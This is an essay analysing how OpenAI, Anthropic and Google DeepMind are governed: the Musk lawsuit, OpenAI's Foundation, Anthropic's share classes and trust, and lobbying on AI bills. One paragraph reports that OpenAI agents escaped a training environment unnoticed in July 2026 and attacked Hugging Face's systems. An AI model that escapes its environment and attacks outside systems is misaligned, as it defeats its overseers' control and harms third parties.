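Musk sued in February 2024, and again in federal court that August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the organization he had funded into a business. He wanted the damages paid into a charitable trust and the for-profit company undone (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk told the jury the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity" (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

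Musk's lawyers had also obtained a journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. In 2017, while the founders were arguing about a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in it, "what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. In court, Molo pressed him on the second entry, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

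Brockman and Altman gave the jury a different account of the break with Musk. They said he had demanded control of OpenAI and, when they refused, stopped funding it, tried to make it part of Tesla and eventually left it for dead. They said he sued only after it had succeeded and he had started a competitor. If that is right, they went ahead without Musk because he had walked away and OpenAI needed another source of money.

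Brockman's journal is better evidence of motive than OpenAI's public statements, because he was writing for himself. It shows that he was thinking about becoming very rich while OpenAI was still a charity. In the same year, Altman explained OpenAI's nonprofit status by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". A researcher who joined because of that statement might reasonably have felt misled after reading the journal.

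Brockman could want a billion dollars and also want AGI to go well, and his journal covers only one founder. The "morally bankrupt" entry suggests that he took the nonprofit promise seriously enough to feel guilty about breaking it, though he worried about wronging Musk, not the public. Neither entry shows that the founders made their promise in 2015 intending to break it, nor do the founding emails, in which Musk treats the mission as a recruiting tool and also seems terrified of DeepMind.

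The jury did not have to decide any of this, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that verdict on May 18, 2026, in less than two hours, after three weeks of testimony. Musk had three years to bring his claims. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said substantial evidence supported it.

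OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision" but a substantive one, and that OpenAI was "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". Molo replied, correctly, that the jury had made no finding on whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They accepted OpenAI's argument that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

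Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his statement calling the verdict a "calendar technicality". The judge suggested that he would struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact, and even a successful appeal might only lead to another trial.

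### The first year under the conditions

After the restructuring, Not For Private Gain set OpenAI five tests for the following year. The group wanted the directors to keep their two roles apart, and the Foundation to appoint a new director with relevant expertise and a chief executive independent of the company. It also wanted proper staff for the safety committee and more information for the public.

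The Foundation met the requirement for a new director on September 9, 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its own board but not the company's. In *OpenAI Report Card*, published for the anniversary, other critics say OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". They call the appointment a public relations move, noting that Christiano arrived about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices.

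The timing suggests that OpenAI was under pressure. But a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to cause it trouble, and Christiano is close to the kind of director Not For Private Gain had asked for. The critics have a stronger case about how many directors the two boards share. Of the Foundation's 11 directors, all but Christiano and Kolter also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

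The critics also object to deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have invested. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. Court documents from the Musk case show that Altman's stakes in companies that have dealt with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. He may own almost none of OpenAI, but he can still gain from its growth through its suppliers, which weakens the argument that he has no financial reason to cut corners. OpenAI's board is supposed to have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who counts as independent.

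On safety, *OpenAI Report Card* lists four teams that OpenAI has dissolved: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Preparedness and Mission Alignment, whose job was to promote the company's mission. Its summary suggests that all four closed after the restructuring, but its details show that the closures took place over about two years, with Superalignment closing in 2024. A company can also close a team and move its work elsewhere. Still, it was odd for OpenAI to close the team named after the mission when it had just told two states that the mission came first.

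OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before its most serious known safety failure. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents escaped a training environment unnoticed and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general is investigating. OpenAI later disclosed several other incidents and asked the state's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits.

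The agreement does not require the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, although the critics say it does. The Foundation can ask the company for people and resources, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree, but there is no required minimum. A handful of part-time directors could therefore satisfy the agreement while overseeing thousands of engineers.

After OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, investors also had reason to worry about the Foundation, because it might actually use its powers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the US securities regulator to pause the listing or put conditions on it until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its governance, since many investors would be surprised to learn that a nonprofit still controlled the company.

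Outsiders may not find out if OpenAI's safety committee lets a dangerous model through because the company needs the revenue. The committee doesn't have to publish its decisions, and a September 2024 document setting out its powers wasn't public when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release it. The attorneys general could intervene, but they would first have to learn about the decision from the directors or someone inside the company.

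## Do special company structures hold a company to its mission?

OpenAI's strictest obligations come from its agreements with two attorneys general, who had power over it because it began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, and its mission depends on Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) and on powers that its founders wrote into its charter. Google DeepMind has neither PBC status nor such charter powers.

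### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't specify how much weight each gets, so a board that gave up a tenth of its profit for the mission and one that gave up a thousandth could both say they had balanced the three.

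Shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and mission only if they own enough shares. Section 367 of Delaware's corporate code sets the minimum at 2% of the company, which several shareholders can reach together. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion. At the offer price of $83 in November, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. By going public, Anthropic gave small funds and rich individuals a right that only its largest backers had held before.

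They would probably lose, judging by the first case on the subject. In 2025 a private PBC's shareholders sued directors who had negotiated a loan from two existing investors. The loan could convert into shares, raising the two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and the other shareholders complained that the directors hadn't properly looked for a better deal. Judge Nathan Cook dismissed the claims in July 2026.

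When directors sell control of an ordinary Delaware company, they must get shareholders the best price they reasonably can. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026), Cook held that PBC directors must instead balance the three interests.

Cook also applied a test lenient to directors. Their decision stands if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and did nothing so bad that no sensible person would approve it. He took that last condition to rule out only outright waste. Owning the company's shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

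Simmerman and colleagues, who work at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Anthropic on its listing, emphasize how much protection and flexibility the ruling gives boards. But the ruling protects a board that delays a dangerous model and also one that reads the safety report, briefly considers it and releases the model anyway.

Delaware Code's *Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023) also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives it reports on, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

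Giving up public benefit corporation status has become easier. When Delaware created the form in 2013, a company needed approval from two-thirds of its shares to leave it. The legislature abolished that requirement in 2020. Now a majority of the voting power can approve the change after the board proposes it, unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar. Under this default rule, Anthropic's founders could win the vote by themselves, but the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust chooses most of the board.

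### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic divides money and power among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and can remove four of the seven directors | No |
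| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders choose them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that the founders would keep their majority even if they gave away 98% of their ordinary shares. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the F share follows the split among the Class A votes. The F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

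The trust's share of board seats never expires, so after the founders leave, the trust would still choose four directors and the public would choose three. Anthropic has in effect asked people to rely on its founders now and on the trustees later.

In 2023 the trust could choose one of Anthropic's five directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's choices now made up most of the board, after the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when he looked into whether the trust really elected a majority.

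Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, lists three directors from the trust and three others in early October. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so for months the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted him even by voting together. The new charter also limits the trust by requiring additional approval for one of its four seats, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

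The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic went public. The four trustees in office were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, though Anthropic lists it among the trust's areas of expertise. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

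### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's shareholders have apparently always had some way to overrule the trust, but outsiders have struggled to find out what it is. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not showing that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. The post on LessWrong found nothing in the company's certificate that allowed the trust to be overridden, and concluded that the power must be in the trust's own agreement, which wasn't public.

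The listing changed who has the most control. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Needing the employees' consent limits the founders' power, but the employees work for them, and most presumably own shares.

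### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would bring in $10 billion over the next six months, and its safety team wants to spend those months testing it.

If Amodei agrees with the safety team, hardly anyone can stop the delay. Public shareholders could vote against the founders' three directors, but they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. They could sue, but they would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or wildly irrational. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has a general vote. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments are due in the year after September 30. It could probably pay, because it kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it.

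Shareholders can put the most pressure on the company by selling their shares. A 10% fall from the offer price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million on the fifth of their shares that they haven't pledged to give away. Employees would also lose money, and some might leave. The board could order Amodei to release the model, but only if a majority were willing to overrule both the chief executive and the safety team.

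If Amodei wants to release the model immediately, the trustees can't order a delay. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They can give advice and hope that the trust's four directors agree. If the founders' three directors side with Amodei, all four must vote for the delay for it to pass. If one of the four seats is empty, the vote is tied 3–3, and Amodei would break the tie under the pre-listing charter.

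The trustees could remove a director who disagreed with them and appoint another, but the model might be released before the new director arrived. If the trustees forced a delay, the founders could ask the employees to help overrule the trust. People outside the company who feared the model would have no say unless they held enough shares to sue.

The structure therefore helps a chief executive who wants to be careful much more than it restrains one who doesn't. Anthropic's founders may have intended this, since they trusted themselves and feared their future investors. But it means the company's caution depends mostly on its executives for now, as it would without a trust.

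### Google DeepMind's attempts at independence

An ordinary company's board can also delay a product for safety. Courts rarely second-guess such decisions, and directors can argue that a disaster would cost shareholders more than a delay. A special structure matters when caution would clearly lose money permanently. Alphabet's directors would have to defend that caution as good for shareholders in the long run, while Anthropic's could defend it as good for humanity.

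Google DeepMind's position inside Alphabet matters more than this legal difference. If its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted to delay a model, Alphabet's management could overrule him, and no trust or charity would have the right to intervene on his behalf.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it didn't publish the members' names. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One proposal was a structure that nonprofits use, because the founders thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

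Timing may explain better than sincerity why the founders of DeepMind and Anthropic got different results. DeepMind's founders were asking for independence when Google already owned the company, and Google had little reason to give up control of something it had paid for. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they were still negotiating with investors who wanted to buy in.

### Three companies under the same pressure

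Lévesque compares three companies with different legal forms: an ordinary corporation, a charity that became a public benefit corporation (PBC), and a PBC with a trust. Lévesque concludes that they behave similarly when money and mission conflict, which suggests that legal form makes little difference. Lévesque's explanation is that AI costs so much that all three need to please investors. Even with $33.2 billion in revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

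OpenAI fits this account well, since it removed the caps on its investors' returns when new funding depended on a restructuring. Google fits too, since it promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and deleted that promise from its published principles in 2025, while its rivals were selling to the military.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic lost government business by refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the claim that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favor of money is too strong. The dispute still supports Lévesque's narrower point that structure alone doesn't force a company to follow its mission. Nothing made public suggests that the trust or Anthropic's legal duties compelled the refusal, and its executives seem to have made the decision themselves.

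In *Coming Soon*, a summary released two weeks before the full report, Lévesque (2026) expects public listings to weaken the mission further but also to help shareholder activists. At Anthropic, activists can't win a vote without the founders, so lawsuits are probably more useful. Shareholders can sue over how the company balances profit against its mission, and people who buy shares can sue if Anthropic misled them. A safety promise carries more legal risk in a prospectus than in a blog post.

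### Staff and suppliers who own a share of the future

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, blames different people. It starts from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of why public companies tend to abandon their social commitments.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to make it more profitable by polluting offers $110. A shareholder willing to give up $30 to keep the company clean would refuse if the decision were theirs alone. But one shareholder among a million almost never decides the result, so they take the extra $10. Enough shareholders do this for the bid to succeed, even though most of them wanted it to fail. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and drop the company's social commitments before anyone bids, so that a bidder has nothing to gain.

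Hart and Zingales suggest writing the social purpose into the charter, giving some shareholders extra votes, or setting up a board that shareholders can't easily replace. Anthropic has done all three. Its F and T shares would defeat a hostile bid.

The chapter argues that such defenses guard against the wrong threat. AI companies depend on scarce researchers and on computing power from a few giant suppliers, and they pay for both partly with stakes in their future profits. The chapter calls these researchers and suppliers "superstakeholders". They can pressure a company without votes, because they can leave or withhold what it needs. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft used this power to get Altman reinstated after the board fired him.

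Anthropic has taken away its suppliers' votes, but they have other kinds of influence. Google sells Anthropic computing power, owns part of it, competes with it through DeepMind, and has agreed to provide another $10 billion if it meets certain conditions. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

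If Mowshowitz is right about the S-1, Anthropic has given its employees part of the power to overrule the trust. The chapter describes employees as one of the groups most likely to push for profit. They would have a financial stake in any vote on whether to let the trust delay a model, because the outcome would affect the value of their shares.

Employees with shares might vote for caution even at their own expense. Anthropic tries to hire people who would accept losing their shares for the sake of safety, and Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts that workers who joined for a mission will resist changes to it. The revolt by OpenAI's staff in 2023 doesn't show whether loyalty or money is the stronger motive, because both gave them a reason to revolt.

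### Guardians who defeat their own purpose

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, worry about what happens when the people charged with protecting a company's mission use their power. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

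In 2021 that board announced that it would stop licensing Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes the boycotts and lawsuits that followed. Several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, which lost more than a fifth of its market value in six months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

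Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis. The directors who fired Altman didn't trust him to run OpenAI safely, but he ended up back in charge and most of them lost their seats. He thinks OpenAI's new Foundation could eventually repeat the mistake, even if its current directors are unlikely to do anything drastic.

Two failures are a small sample, and both should count for somewhat less than a clear-cut case. Unilever's shares also suffered in that period from its unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. Ben & Jerry's board had coexisted with Unilever for two decades before the dispute, and guardians of a mission who quietly prevent bad decisions don't get news coverage. OpenAI's directors might have failed because they explained themselves badly, which would be a weaker argument against giving directors such power.

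The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg for more than a century without a comparable disaster. It owns a large part of the company, so it loses money when the company does. Ben & Jerry's independent directors bore almost none of Unilever's losses. Anthropic's trustees also have no financial interest in the company, by design, which makes their motives easier to trust but gives investors a reason to fear them. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so its position is closer to the Carlsberg Foundation's.

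Fried prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because, when he was writing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He expects trustees who know this to back down before a dispute escalates. AI Lab Watch had objected to the same power because it might leave the trust unable to do anything important. They agree on how the power works but disagree about whether trustees should be able to prevail over investors.

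The listing has weakened Fried's argument for the investors' side. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so public shareholders who object to what the trust does presumably can't assemble a supermajority without them.

### The case for the structures

In its S-1, Anthropic gives little explanation for choosing the PBC form beyond saying that it is consistent with the company's commitment to AI safety and responsibility. When Bernanke joined the trust in June, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, spoke of "a dual responsibility" to understand AI's economic effects and act on them. Bernanke said that how AI turns out will depend partly on the institutions people build around it. Anthropic published both statements in its own announcement, so they were unlikely to be critical.

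A better defense is that the form permits directors to give up money for the mission, which matters when a bidder makes an offer or a shareholder objects. Cook's ruling supports this. Anthropic's directors would take a much smaller legal risk than directors of an ordinary company if they gave up a large sum to benefit humanity.

Anthropic also says that it designed the trust for "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company, so years without a public clash between the trust and the founders don't show whether the trust works. Fried would want to see 10 or 15 years of it before recommending it to anyone else.

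Outsiders can already check whether the trustees keep their board seats filled. By early October, Kreps's seat had been empty for more than four months, while Anthropic was preparing to go public and the trust's majority mattered most.

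## Does the mission win deference from lawmakers and regulators?

Lawmakers could hold a company to its mission when its own structure can't, but critics think mission language makes lawmakers less demanding. Officials might treat the company's executives as public-spirited experts, accept its voluntary promises instead of writing rules, or let it help write the rules.

Oil and drug companies have influenced officials for decades without promising to benefit humanity, so AI companies would have some influence even without that promise. It is harder to tell whether the promise adds to their influence.

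### Altman at the Senate

On May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he asked for a new agency to license the most powerful AI models. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't remember large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency, and seemed astonished to learn that he had no equity in OpenAI.

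Few executives get a reception like Altman's. Hansmann's theory of nonprofits helps to explain it, since Altman seemed to have nothing to gain. Senator Kennedy didn't ask about his stakes in other companies.

OpenAI was less keen on regulation in Europe. The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the law, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 shouldn't count as high-risk in itself. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, but he withdrew the remark two days later.

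Both positions are defensible, since Altman wanted licenses for future models much more powerful than GPT-3. But Congress had no licensing bill close to passing, so asking for one carried little risk, while the European law was about to apply to products that OpenAI was already selling. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be "disastrous", although he had requested something close to that in 2023. By September 2026 he was calling for independent testing before release.

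Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied what senators took from testimony like Altman's. Leach grouped short passages by theme from six hearings the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Industry witnesses and senators kept returning to three ideas: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values.

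The idea about benefits is closest to mission language. Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but said its current systems couldn't do this. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach found that senators often dropped the companies' caveats in this way.

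The study shows that senators and executives talked alike, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom. Senators had heard for decades that technology brings progress. One of the grandest claims, that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Leach also writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but the paper's list puts only eight of the 21 witnesses purely in that category. Counting academics and former employees with some tie to the industry brings the number to 13, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and testified about its safety problems.

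Blumenthal didn't simply defer to the companies either. He said a pause wasn't going to happen, but in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI, roughly as Altman had suggested. Congress never passed the proposal. The mission may have won Altman a friendly hearing, but Congress's inaction also suited companies that had never claimed such a mission.

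### Promises in place of rules

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and protect the models from theft. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%, and 11 companies scored zero on the promise to protect their models from theft.

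The Biden administration imposed rules despite the companies' promises. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

OpenAI proposed a more direct exchange two months later, in its suggestions for Trump's AI plan. Companies would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and in return get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. OpenAI's argument relied heavily on competition with China. Congress considered a simpler version, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

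Anthropic has also supported turning voluntary promises into law. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and penalizes them for breaking their commitments. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

A law that requires what a company already does costs it very little at first, but the penalties in SB 53 make it more expensive to abandon the commitment. The law's weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

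### Three state bills

The companies took public positions on three state bills that would have constrained them to different degrees. The strictest, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue if a developer failed to do so and a disaster followed.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
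| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it | Became law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed it after the governor signed it, and asked for a federal law | Raised doubts about its breadth, then welcomed it after the signing | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it | Became law after the governor had it softened |

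All three companies promise to benefit humanity, yet they disagreed about each bill. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, lawmakers adopted many of them, and Dario Amodei then gave the governor a cautiously favorable view of the bill. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, therefore oversimplifies Anthropic's position on SB 1047 by writing that the company opposed it and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. But Anthropic did help weaken SB 1047, because one of the changes it wanted stopped the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred.

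The governor's veto gave OpenAI and Google the outcome they wanted, but Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had no comparable mission, had also opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had the best reputation for safety, didn't get the law even though it had come to favor it.

SB 53 is better evidence that the companies shaped the rules. It turned their own safety frameworks into a legal standard, and New York's governor then brought the RAISE Act closer to it. Although the companies could weaken these laws, they could not prevent them. California passed SB 53 over the objections of trade groups that represent most of the industry, and New York's legislature had passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act despite heavy lobbying.

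### The bill Anthropic wrote

In October 2026 Politico published a draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers in private. Congress already had the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. As Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains, both bills would have outside evaluators assess the leading companies for catastrophic risk, and both would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic's draft is weaker in several ways:

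- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from allowing the release.
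- State legislatures and courts couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress.

Lansing adds that the government could act only against an imminent risk that a model would kill "more than 50 people". Hashim thinks the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape their developer's control, and automated AI research. But he concludes that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

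Anthropic had publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Amodei called it too blunt and wanted a federal standard instead, so overriding state laws isn't a complete reversal. But the draft differs greatly from the company's public warnings. Ten days after it leaked, Anthropic told investors that it advocated rules that could slow its growth relative to competitors. That is probably true of the audits, but much less true of the restrictions on the Commerce Department.

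Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's explanation that Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The company had reason to be afraid, because the administration had already acted against it. Even so, lawmakers would have been wrong to treat the draft as advice from a disinterested expert, and safety advocates didn't treat it that way. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one advocate was "viscerally angry". Anthropic said it would revise the section on state laws and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

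### Two opposite charges of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Critics with opposing complaints accuse Anthropic of wanting this. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting startups. Hashim thinks Anthropic's proposed rules are too weak.

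Sacks' version has some economic logic. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". A large company can afford lawyers and safety staff that a startup can't. But SB 53 exempts startups and smaller companies, and Anthropic praised that exemption. The law mostly binds Anthropic and a few equally rich rivals, which had published their own similar frameworks.

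Research on regulatory capture gives more support to Hashim's worry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

Fifteen of the 17 experts said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Only seven mentioned cultural capture through status, in which officials go along with people they look up to. Of these four kinds of influence, it is the closest match for the claim that mission language wins deference. The interviews record opinions rather than measured effects, and they took place before the companies began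 spending heavily on politics.

### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly triple its earlier level, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to previous years. The Norwegian news site digi.no reported these Financial Times figures in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

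Lobbying spending continued to grow in the summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in those three months.

A company that could rely on officials' goodwill would need to lobby less. OpenAI and Anthropic spend less on lobbying than Google and Meta, but they are younger companies and their spending is catching up quickly, so the gap probably doesn't show that their missions lower their lobbying costs.

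Election spending is much larger. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political funds before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and OpenAI investors, wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Public First Action belongs to a rival network that supports more regulation. Earle reports that Anthropic gave it $40 million in two donations.

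The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Of the $50.7 million they spent on the primaries, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing him. He lost in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts the spending from campaign finance records, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the results. Bot Mutiny also reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

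OpenAI welcomed Bores' law after the governor signed it. A few months later, a fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped finance was spending millions to keep Bores out of Congress. Brockman's donations aren't OpenAI's, but a lawmaker considering a similar bill would probably remember the spending against Bores better than OpenAI's praise.

In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. When Wired asked him about the donations in early 2026, he said they served OpenAI's mission of making sure AI benefits everyone.

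Brockman may well believe this. If AI will cure diseases and a friendly president will help companies build it sooner, a donation to that president helps humanity. But Anthropic's donation to the other side also fits its mission, if careful regulation prevents a disaster. A mission that doesn't define benefit can justify almost any political donation. It may make the donor feel better about giving, but it gives officials very little guidance on which policy is best.

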